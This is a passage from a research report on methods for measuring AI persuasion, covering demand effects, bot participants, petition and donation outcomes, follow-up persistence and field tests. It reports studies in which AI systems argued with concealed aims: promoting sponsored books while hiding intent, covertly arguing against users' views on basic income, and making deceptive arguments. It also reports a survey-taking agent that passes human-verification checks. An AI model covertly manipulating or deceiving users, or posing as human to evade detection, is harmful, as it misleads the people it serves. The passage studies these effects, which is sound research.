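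For opinions, researchers can adapt a method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017), which deliberately hints at the answers researchers expect and measures how much participants' responses change. Just before the final rating, a random half of each group reads that the researchers expect high ratings, and the other half reads that they expect low ones. Suppose the persuasion group averages 57 after the high hint and 55 after the low one, and the houseplant group averages 51 and 49. The true effect then lies between 55 − 51 = 4 points and 57 − 49 = 8 points, as long as the hints influence ratings at least as much as participants' own guesses about what the researchers expected.

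De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough. For AI persuasion, their conclusion is most convincing when researchers compare two persuaders. In the British contest with debaters, for example, the full-speed AI and the slowed-down AI both argued openly, so any wish to please the researchers should have affected both groups about equally and largely cancelled out. Demand effects are also unlikely to explain all of the 9-point average effect in the British study of 707 issues, though a 2- or 3-point effect measured against a neutral chat is much easier to doubt.

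### Participants who are not people

A participant may also be a program. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys while maintaining a consistent human character. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks, including logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that machines can do but most people can't, so a participant who completes one is probably a bot. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

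The fact that an agent can pass doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and later papers overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one. One author works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that researchers examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that was probably not written by a human. At a 13th company, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses, which is more suspect responses than the other 12 supplied combined, so the choice of supplier matters a great deal. Prolific funded the work and built the detector, and it has a commercial interest in a low number. A detector that examines written text may also miss an agent that only moves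 sliders.

*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the survey researcher Leib Litman traced many apparent bots to workers abroad who knew little English and took surveys for money. Such participants can't follow the AI's arguments, so including them would make the AI look less persuasive.

AI participants could bias the result either way. If they make up a share b of both groups:

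measured effect = (1 − b) × effect on people + b × effect on AI participants

Suppose 5% of participants are AI agents and the true effect on people is 2 points. If the agents stick to an assigned character and never change their ratings, the study will measure 1.9 points. If they are persuaded by every good argument and move by 40 points, it will measure 3.9, nearly twice the true effect. If the true effect were 6 points, the same agents would raise the measured effect to 7.7. Small effects are again the most vulnerable, and contamination can inflate them as well as shrink them.

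Some participants paste the AI's messages into another chatbot and send back its replies. They give their own ratings at the end but may never have read the arguments. Researchers can block pasting and also record typing speed to catch replies that arrive too fast to have been typed, such as 80 words in two seconds.

These checks are safest to run before the computer assigns anyone to a group. If one type of chat exposes more bots than the other, removing people afterwards can make the groups different. This is another reason to give the control group a chat of the same length. Researchers can report the effect with and without the participants they suspect.

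## Measuring what people do

Behavioural outcomes are things a participant does, as opposed to opinions they report. Moving a slider to report an opinion takes almost no effort, but signing a petition takes a minute and a real name, donating takes money, and voting takes a trip to the polling station. The table compares these three outcomes with a question about what people intend to do.

| Outcome | Example | Cost to researchers | Main weakness |
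|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | "How likely are you to vote for the charge?" | One more question | People often fail to do what they say they will |
| Small real action | Signing a petition during the survey | A working petition and a way to count signatures | It is so easy that people may do it out of politeness |
| Costly action | Giving part of a bonus to the campaign | The bonuses, and usually more participants | The sums are small, and people are giving away money they have only just received |
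| Official record | Turnout in a voter file | Permission to match people to records, a long wait and a very large sample | Few actions leave a record |

### What stated intentions predict

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV or who weren't sure whether they had been. HPV is a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. Some parents chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes, some read government health material and some received no message. Both the chat and the reading material raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating their child within a year. Neither detectably affected reported vaccinations, donations to an immunisation charity or clicks on a link to book an appointment.

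The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on vaccination. After 45 days, 82 children had been vaccinated, about 9% of those whose parents were still responding. With roughly 220 parents in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups was more than 5 percentage points, so the chatbot could have raised vaccination from 9% to 13% without the researchers detecting it. Some parents may also have needed longer than 45 days to arrange an appointment.

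Intentions help predict who will act. *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions* reports that 75.0% of people who said in early 2021 that they were willing to be vaccinated had been vaccinated by May, compared with 13.2% of those who were hesitant. But persuasion researchers need to know which message will change behaviour, and asking about intentions may be a poor way to find out, even when it predicts well who will act.

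In *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, researchers sent reminders to patients, then showed the same four reminders to 3,181 people online and asked about their intentions. A video slightly increased interest in the vaccine online, but not among the patients. Telling people to claim a dose set aside for them had worked well with patients but did not raise intentions online.

*Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mismatch in trials with 314,824 patients of a Californian health system. In an online experiment, several messages about COVID-19 boosters, including one that corrected misconceptions about eligibility, had raised people's stated intentions to get a booster. When the health system texted these messages to patients, none had a detectable advantage over a simple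 reminder. Reminders did increase vaccination, so many patients may have been forgetting to get the booster, which better arguments would not fix.

Evidence from a much wider range of subjects supports asking about attitudes and intentions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O’Keefe, 2021) reviewed 317 studies of 22 choices people make when writing persuasive messages. The alternatives’ relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. If that holds for AI, developers can usually find the most effective way to change behaviour by asking people what they think or intend.

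### How researchers counted signatures

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. They ran two preregistered studies with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each person talked with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the AI tried to get them to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. It had instructions not to reveal this aim. The control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic such as recycling.

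Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate page, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which is much better than counting people who say they would sign. However, the researchers passed the names and email addresses to the petition site without keeping them, so they couldn't check later for false names or dead email accounts.

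In the first study, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the AI raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. The researchers also measured three actions that helped the organisation behind the petition.

| Action | Added by the AI |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 pp |
| Leaving a donation with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 pp |
| Giving away part of one's own bonus | 4.9 pp of the bonus, or about 8p |
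| Clicking up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p a click | 2.3 clicks, or about 7p |

The AI was much less successful when people had to give up money or effort. The result for clicking was also no longer statistically significant without a petition about child poverty. In Google DeepMind's policy studies, Gemini likewise raised petition signing but had no detectable effect on donations. In both cases, a campaign that needs money or volunteers would get a misleading impression from the signatures alone.

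In the second study, with 9,950 people in March 2026, the AI raised petition signing by 19.7 points. The AI models, some of the petitions and most of the instructions had changed, so it is hard to say why the effect grew. Instructions to give facts about the issue were used in both studies, and their effect rose from about 12 points to 16. This suggests that better instructions explain only part of the increase.

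### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second study compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants. Hackenburg and colleagues took them from research on what gets people to act.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act |
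| Identity labelling | Encourage people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Win agreement in small steps, from a shared value to a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and evidence that the cause is important and urgent |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action can achieve |
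| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven |

Every strategy increased signing. The combined strategy raised it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Information about the issue came last, at 16.2. The margin of error on the difference between any two strategies is about 4 points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance, but the 7.5-point gap between first and last is probably real.

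For a developer worried about misuse, the similarity of the results across techniques may matter more than their ranking, because banning one technique would do little if the AI could get almost as many signatures with another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way would be getting people to talk to it at all.

### Can attitude effects predict behaviour effects?

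Hackenburg and colleagues' central claim from the petition studies is that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. The first study had 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of conversation. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. They conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to which AI, or which instructions, will change behaviour.

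But a correlation calculated from 15 or 8 points is very imprecise. To get an approximate 95% interval, researchers convert the correlation r into a quantity z whose chance error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of conditions. In the first study, r = 0.05 gives z = 0.05, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √12 = 0.29. The interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.55. The same calculation for the second study gives a range from −0.6 to 0.8. The true correlation could therefore be zero, moderately negative or strong enough for attitudes to be a useful guide.

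Chance error in the effects themselves also pulls the measured correlation towards zero:

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

The first study had about 430 people in each condition, so each estimated effect on signing had a standard error of about 2 points. If the true effects also varied between conditions with an SD of 2 points, half of the variance in the measured effects would be noise, giving a reliability of 0.5. If the attitude effects had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would then show up as only 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.38, which is well inside the interval.

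Hackenburg and colleagues correctly say in their abstract that they found no evidence of a correlation, but in a heading they call the effects uncorrelated, which the data can't establish. Testing more people under the same 15 conditions would reduce the noise in each effect, but estimating the correlation precisely would also require many more conditions.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

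The petition studies have better evidence that attitudes can mislead about behavior. In the first study, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random mix of other persuasive instructions. The effects on signing were about 12 and 13 percentage points, respectively. With roughly 2,100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in signing is at most 3 points. Facts could therefore have added a point or two to signing, but they did not nearly triple the effect as they did for attitudes.

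The second study repeated the test with a preregistered analysis. Giving facts about the issue was again among the best of the eight approaches at raising support for the petition, but it was the worst at getting signatures. A campaign that chose its chatbot by testing attitudes could have picked the one least effective at getting signatures, though even that one raised signing by 16 points.

The pattern was similar for how much participants felt they had learned. In the first study, conditions in which people said they had learned more tended to have larger effects on support for the petition (r = 0.87), while the correlation for signing was −0.15. Even with only 15 conditions, the approximate intervals for the two correlations don't overlap (0.65 to 0.96 for support and −0.6 to 0.4 for signing). However, learning and support are both self-reported, so people who enjoyed a conversation might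 rate both generously without being any more willing to give an email address.

The most likely explanation is that the AI affected different people in different ways. Its effects on attitudes were mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and its effects on behaviour were mostly among people who did. Political scientists call the first effect "persuasion", using the word more narrowly than this report does, and the second "mobilisation". For example, a resident who already favours the traffic charge doesn't have to be convinced of it, but may not sign a petition until someone asks.

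Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents already support the charge. Chatbot A gives facts, which raise the ratings of the other 400 by 10 points and lead 20 of them to sign a petition. Chatbot B helps people plan how to act. It changes nobody's rating, but 150 of the 600 supporters sign the petition.

| | Rise in average rating | Extra signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4 points | 20 |
| Chatbot B | 0 points | 150 |

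Someone who measured only attitudes would conclude that chatbot B had failed.

Supporters also have less room to move up a rating scale, which could artificially produce part of this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the difference. The comparison of supporters with everyone else was exploratory, though, so a new study should test the difference as a main hypothesis.

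Whether a change in belief carries over to action can also depend on which side the AI argues. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, but when participants wrote mock social media posts, the AI arguing against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote and the AI arguing for it had little. Measuring belief alone would have missed this difference. However, nobody was going to read the posts, and people might write differently for their friends.

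### A fundraising contest

After comparing how AI and expert persuaders affected policy attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues compared their effects on donations of real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group had a non-political chat with an AI.

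Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The study measured the 14.7-point gap between them more precisely than either effect alone, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1, because the control group had only 341 people, compared with 1,528 for Claude and 1,019 for the canvassers.

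The AI's donation rate was 6.0 percentage points higher than the canvassers', and its donors gave a share of their bonus that was 12.9 percentage points larger. The first figure compares everyone the computer assigned to each persuader. The second compares only donors, who may differ between the two groups because some people who gave after talking to the AI would have given a canvasser nothing. Researchers should use the average donation across all participants in each group, counting people who gave nothing as zero.

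The result also complicates the petition studies' finding about facts. Claude was instructed to give concrete information about what individual donations achieve, so facts about the results of an action may encourage people to take it, even if facts about the wider issue add little. But Claude was tested with only this one set of instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of Claude's success came from them.

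Participants' own ratings don't establish why they donated. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The gap was largest for helping them plan how to act, although Claude's instructions were about the impact of donations. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything.

In the first petition study, the AI was told to win signatures, and it raised donations by only 4.9 percentage points of the bonus. Claude, which was told to raise money, increased donations far more. The studies differed in other ways too, but researchers should expect an AI to have its largest effect on whatever it is told to pursue. A model that seems harmless when researchers measure a side effect may have a much larger effect when they tell it to aim for that outcome. Giving away part of a £1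 bonus is also very different from making a monthly donation out of one's wages.

### Choosing a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the study that offered people a dollar in place of their book, also measured how often an AI could steer them to a particular product. In early 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks chose one from an online catalogue, expecting to receive it. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

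Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading AI models. After participants had decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar, the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored and what the study was about, and let them decide again.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
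|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | −1.2 pp |
| AI shows sponsored books first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | −3.2 pp |
| AI promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | about −5 pp |
| AI promotes them, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | −5.0 pp |
| AI promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% | about −5 pp |

Talking to an AI made little difference unless the researchers told it to sell. Even then, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, and only 14.6% did when the AI was told to hide its intent. The label and warning did not significantly reduce sales, but the researchers tested them on a separate group of people, two weeks after the first three versions. The 5.7-point difference between labelled and unlabelled promotion is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison within one randomised study.

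A sponsored book was easy to choose because it cost participants nothing. Only 30% to 39% of them kept their book when the researchers offered a dollar for it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. So the AI was often changing a choice that people cared little about, and it might have less influence over the choice of a laptop or pension.

The drop after debriefing understates how often people with a sponsored book changed their minds, because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book left to give up. If about 35% of people kept their book and 61% of those books were sponsored, about 21% of the group had kept a sponsored book. A 5-point fall would mean that nearly a quarter of those people changed their minds, assuming nobody else did. Someone who chose a book for good reasons has little cause to reject it after learning it was sponsored, so this kind of second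 choice can help separate manipulation from honest persuasion. But some people may have given up a book they still wanted because they were annoyed at the deception.

The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. This did not affect the choices, because nobody knew about it during the experiment.

### When a rating is enough

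Researchers can rely on attitudes when they want to know about opinion. If the city council will look at polls before deciding on the traffic charge, a 6-point rise in support matters whether or not anybody signs a petition. Researchers can also use attitudes and intentions to narrow down a long list of similar messages before an expensive trial, as O'Keefe recommends.

Attitude measures are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour when the AI models or strategies being compared work in different ways, for example when one gives facts and another helps people make plans. They also mislead when most of the audience already agrees, or when people are willing to act but face a practical obstacle such as booking an appointment. Even a reliable change in attitudes doesn't show how many people will act.

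Adding a real action to a study of attitudes is usually worthwhile, because most of the expense is in recruiting people and running the conversations. A pilot can show whether the action is too easy or too hard. The shopping study first offered $2 for the book, but almost everyone took the money, so it cut the offer to $1 to get enough variation to measure.

Researchers also need to decide which outcome to measure first. In the petition studies, people rated the petition just before they had the chance to sign it, and someone who has just declared strong support may sign to be consistent. Randomizing the order across participants would show whether it matters.

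## Finding out how long the effect lasts

Most persuasion studies take their final rating minutes after the chat, when participants still remember the AI's arguments and nobody has had time to answer them. If Zaller is right that people answer survey questions from whichever considerations come to mind, part of the effect should fade as participants forget those arguments and hear others. For example, a resident whose support for the traffic charge rose after ten minutes with an AI may support it less after a month of complaints from a neighbour who drives to work. The 6-point effect matters for a city vote in a month only if some of it lasts until then.

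*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that nearly all experiments measured opinions immediately and that few contacted participants again. Among those that did, results ranged from no detectable fading after two months to a loss of more than half the effect after one month.

### Running a follow-up

Researchers should choose a follow-up date that suits the decision they care about, such as a vote, and add at least one other date to see how the effect changes over time. They can ask the same people each time, but repeated questions may make an opinion last longer, because people remember their earlier answers. If the sample is large enough, it is better to assign each person at random to a single follow-up date.

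Follow-up surveys have to include the control group, because belief can fall without any persuasion. In their 2024 experiment on conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people rate 15 well-known theories before and after a chat about a theory they had named themselves. Belief in the listed theories that people initially believed fell by 9.4 points out of 100 in the persuasion group and by 3.3 points in the control group, which heard no argument against any theory. The chat therefore accounts for about 6 of the 9.4 points. Two months later, the gap between the groups was still 5.3 points.

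The control group must also stay untreated until the follow-up. If researchers offer it the persuasive chat after the first ratings, out of fairness, they will have no comparison group a month later. Debriefing people before the follow-up can also shrink the effect, especially if it corrects false claims the AI made. Ethics reviewers decide whether researchers may delay the debriefing.

An invitation that begins "You recently talked to an AI about the traffic charge" would remind people of the arguments, which only the persuasion group saw. Researchers should invite everyone to a survey on local issues and put the original question about the charge among others on parks and bins. Questions about what people remember of the chat should come last.

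To test whether an effect on behaviour lasts, researchers have to give participants another chance to act. About four and a half months after their fundraising contest, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and let them donate from it. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, though the charity still had the money from the first. A campaign that needs a single signature or donation can ask for it during the chat, but one that needs votes in November needs the effect to last until then.

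### Conspiracy theories, policies and candidates

The table compares four follow-ups. All effects are in points on a 0–100 scale. The one-month figure for the British study of 707 issues is approximate, calculated from the share of the effect that remained.

| Study | What people rated | Time since the chat | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory they believed | 2 months | 16.8 | No detectable change |
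| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Policies | 1 month | About 9 | 3 to 4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Trump against Harris | About 1 month | 2 to 3 | About a third of the first effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | Policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 |

In the conspiracy experiment, 774 Americans each named a theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory with 60% of them and discussed neutral subjects, such as whether cats or dogs are better, with the rest. Costello and colleagues asked both groups to rate their belief in the theory again after ten days and after two months. Between the end of the chat and the two-month survey, belief changed by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3, so any loss was probably small compared with the immediate effect of 16.8 points. This result comes from one experiment. A second, with about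 twice as many people, found a smaller immediate effect of 12.3 points and had no follow-up.

Finding "no detectable change" can be weak evidence that an effect lasted. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect was the same 14 days later, at 0.19 scale points. But the margin of error on the change between the two dates was about 0.09 points, so nearly half of the effect could have disappeared without the researchers detecting it.

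Effects on policy opinions faded much more. In the British study of 707 issues, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, puts the remaining share at roughly a third for the American election experiment.

An effect that starts at 2 or 3 points is hard to follow for a month. In one analysis, Lin and colleagues estimated what was left in two steps:

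lasting effect = immediate effect × share of an immediate change that people kept

Random assignment supports the first number but not the second, which comes from relating each person's later change to their earlier one. This method can produce an apparent lasting effect even if the chat does nothing. For example, someone whose real rating is 50 might carelessly answer 40 at the start and 50 both times afterwards, and so appear to have moved 10 points and kept the whole change. Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for the first rating, but they can't fully rule out that some people were already warming to a candidate and would have kept their new view without the AI. Comparing the two groups' average ratings at the follow-up would avoid the problem, but detecting a difference of less than a point takes a very large sample.

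The drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted, while changes in other opinions faded. Costello and colleagues suggest that people thought hard about the AI's evidence, which should make a change last according to the elaboration likelihood model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the British policy chats also relied heavily on facts, and they lost about 60% of their effect in a month.

The kind of belief may matter more. A conspiracy theory is a claim that something happened, and a person who has learned why a favourite piece of evidence for it is wrong may find that evidence hard to believe again. A view on a traffic charge depends on how someone weighs cost against clean air, and people keep coming across reasons on both sides in daily life. Voters in an election hear from the rival campaign every day. But the studies also differed in their participants, their AI models and how they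 chose topics, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) does not fit the idea neatly, because it found that chats with an AI reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, with effects persisting for a month. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning people to discuss either a factual claim or a policy with the same AI, then surveying everyone on the same dates.

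In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people who had discussed British policies with an AI or with a human debater, canvasser or layperson, in most cases about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

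The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster than the humans', because its long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to think of objections. Ten months later, the AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans had kept 5%, but these shares are too uncertain to rank. Dividing the ends of each range by the first effect gives 3% to 26% for the AI and 0% to 26% for the humans. That any effect lasted is still useful evidence against the worry that people gave their original ratings to humour the chatbot, because they are unlikely to be doing so ten months after they talked to it. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

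### People who don't come back

Attrition is the loss of participants between assignment and measurement, and it is usually far higher at a follow-up than on the day of the experiment. In the British study of 707 issues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment but before giving their first final rating. In the conspiracy experiment, about 16% were missing after ten days and 32% after two months. The ten-month survey reached 2,782 of 4,055 people, or 69%.

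In this invented example, an AI moves people by 10 points on the day. After a month, 70% of participants return, and the effect among them is 4 points. If the returners also moved by 10 points at first, persistence among them is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. For everyone, the later effect is:

average effect = share who return × effect among them + share who leave × effect among those who left

If those who left kept none of the effect, the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 points, and persistence falls to 28%. If they kept all of it, the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 points. The survey alone can't show where the true average falls between those figures, or even rule out that some of those who left turned against the AI's position.

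The immediate and later effects have to be measured in the same people. If the people who returned for the follow-up in the example had moved by only 8 points on the day, they would have kept half of the effect, not 40%. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the immediate effects in their ten-month comparison using only the conversations they had followed up.

Costello and colleagues also estimated the effect assuming that participants who did not return had gone back to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. They put this group at 14% of participants, which is lower than the dropout they report for either follow-up. Applying the same assumption to the two-month survey alone gives about 0.68 × 16.8 = 11.4 points, which is still a large effect.

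Equal dropout in both groups is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. The persuasion group might lose people the AI annoyed, while the control group loses people who are busy. Costello and colleagues checked that people in the persuasion group who returned had started with similar beliefs to those who didn't. Researchers can also compare how much these two sets of people changed their beliefs on the day of the conversation, which shows more directly whether easily persuaded people were more likely to return.

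When one group returns at a higher rate, researchers can calculate bounds on the effect. Suppose 72% of the persuasion group and 69% of the control group come back. The researchers remove the highest-rating 4% of the persuasion group's returners, so that the rates match, and recalculate the effect. Then they restore those people and remove the lowest-rating 4% instead. If the effect is positive both times, the extra returners can't explain it, provided the chat made nobody less likely to return. In the ten-month survey, the AI still led human persuaders after a check of this kind.

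### Steady decay or a stable remainder

In the invented example, the effect fell from 10 points to 4 in a month. It may keep shrinking by 60% each month, or it may have dropped quickly to 4 points and stopped there. Both patterns fit the two measurements, but after two months the effect would be 1.6 points under the first and still 4 under the second.

| Months after the chat | Steady decay: 10 × 0.4^months | Fall to a stable level |
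|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 4 |

A third measurement at two months would help separate them, if the sample were large enough to distinguish an effect of 1.6 points from one of 4. Without that measurement, a finding that "40% of the effect persists" doesn't show how much will remain after another month.

The two British policy studies together suggest that fading slows down. If about 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. In the ten-month follow-up, 14% was left, and the bottom of the range was 3%. The two studies used different AI models and issues, so this is weaker evidence than three measurements of the same people would be.

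### Talking to the AI again

The shape of the decay curve matters far more when people hear a chatbot's arguments many times, as daily users might, than after a single conversation. Suppose the AI in the example talks to people once a month and each chat adds 10 points. Under steady decay, 4 points are left just before the second chat and 5.6 before the third, and the amount left before each later chat never exceeds about 6.7. If each chat instead leaves a permanent 4 points, six chats leave 24.

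Later chats may also add less to the effect, because the AI can run out of new arguments and people can lose patience or trust. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports that, in the quiz experiment where Claude argued for right and wrong answers, people who had resisted one of its deceptive arguments complied much less afterwards. Compliance did not drop in this way with human persuaders.

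Researchers have begun to run longer studies. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of weekly conversations in which 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with an AI over four weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants discussed news items with an AI in three sessions, two weeks apart. The conversations reduced belief in false stories but did not lastingly improve people's ability to spot them. If the aim is to teach a skill, a follow-up therefore needs to test participants on new stories as well as the old ones.

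Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied whether an AI gains influence over people as it gathers information about them. They analysed 992 people who asked an AI for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI had summaries of earlier chats for one group, a profile built from a questionnaire for another, and no information about the person for the third. In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and reported being more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness grow faster.

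After the first session, both personalised groups were less receptive to advice than the group with an ordinary AI that knew nothing about them. The memory group's AI had no earlier chats to remember at that point, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that its instructions differed from the ordinary AI's, which may explain the gap. The questionnaire group started 0.39 scale points behind the ordinary group but gained about 0.05 points more per session, which would leave it about 0.2 points behind by the fifth.

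The study provides weaker evidence about repetition, which it measured by the daily rise in ratings, than about personalisation, which it tested by comparing groups. Everyone had five chats, so there was no control group to show how ratings would have changed if people had answered the same questions each day without the AI. The analysis also leaves out the roughly 10% who quit after the first session, who may have liked the AI less. The last survey came straight after the fifth chat, so the study didn't measure whether the closeness lasted.

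To test repeated persuasion on the traffic charge, researchers could give everyone four weekly chats. One group would discuss the charge every week, a second would discuss houseplants for three weeks and the charge in the fourth, and a third would discuss only houseplants. Everyone would rate the charge a month after the final chat. Because the first two groups would both have last discussed the charge in week four, the difference between their ratings would measure the effect of the three extra conversations.

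## Testing persuasion in ordinary use

In 1959 the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments and surveys on persuasion produced different results. In experiments, a single message often changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience. In surveys of election campaigns, only about 5% of people seemed to change their minds. Hovland, who had run many such experiments, thought both results could be right. Everyone in an experiment hears the message, while in ordinary life people mostly hear from the side they already agree with. Experimenters also tended to choose issues people cared less about, and to ask for opinions soon after the message.

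Field experiments have since tested campaigns more reliably and have not shown them to be any more persuasive. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, nine of them their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot-measure votes, where party labels give voters less guidance. They could also persuade people months before a general election, but those effects faded.

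If Hovland's explanation holds for AI, much of the 9-point effect in the British study of 707 issues should disappear among people who aren't paid to discuss politics with a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could change its users' opinions by secretly altering a chatbot's instructions. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search and voice conversations, like commercial products. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless users chose Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, enrolled.

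For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it before any persuasion began. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. In August 2026, a computer then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

| Group | People | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
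|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | A chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the person's view | A chat about autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | One chat that openly argued against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of income. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. In the hidden instructions, they told the chatbot to raise UBI at most once per conversation, only where it fitted naturally, and to add a sentence or two on the assigned side. The chatbot argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents.

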